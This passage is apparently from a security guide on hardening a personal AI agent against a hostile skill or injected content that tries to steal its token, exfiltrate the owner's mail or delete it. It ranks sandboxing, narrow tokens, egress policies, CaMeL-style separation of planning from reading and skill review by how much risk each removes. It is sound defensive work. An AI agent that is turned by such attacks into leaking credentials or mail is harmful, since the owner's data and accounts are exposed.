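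An owner who has only one evening should start by protecting the token, because credentials sit in a few known places, while the routes by which data can leave are numerous and easy to miss. In that time, the owner can realistically turn on the sandbox, keep the key files out of it and replace broad tokens with narrow ones. These steps don't protect the mail, so an owner who cares more about the mail should disconnect it until there is time to control those routes.

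A week is enough to write one egress policy that covers every program on the machine, list the accounts the agent may message and turn off link previews. These measures protect both assets, however the attacker got in. If the figures for the token and the exits describe fixed settings on each host, even unlimited attempts would steal the token on only 2% of such hosts (0.1 × 0.2).

A team with several months can separate planning from reading, as CaMeL does. On these numbers, that halves the remaining risk to the mail. Most of the rest comes from the hostile skill, whose program doesn't need the model. If the team also reviews skills before installation and cuts the chance of a hostile one from 0.3 to 0.05, the risk to the mail falls to about 0.02.

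The table leaves out an attacker who wants to delete the mail, which requires neither the token nor an exit. A mail credential that allows reading but not deleting would prevent that on any of the three budgets, but it only suits an owner who doesn't want the agent to tidy the inbox.
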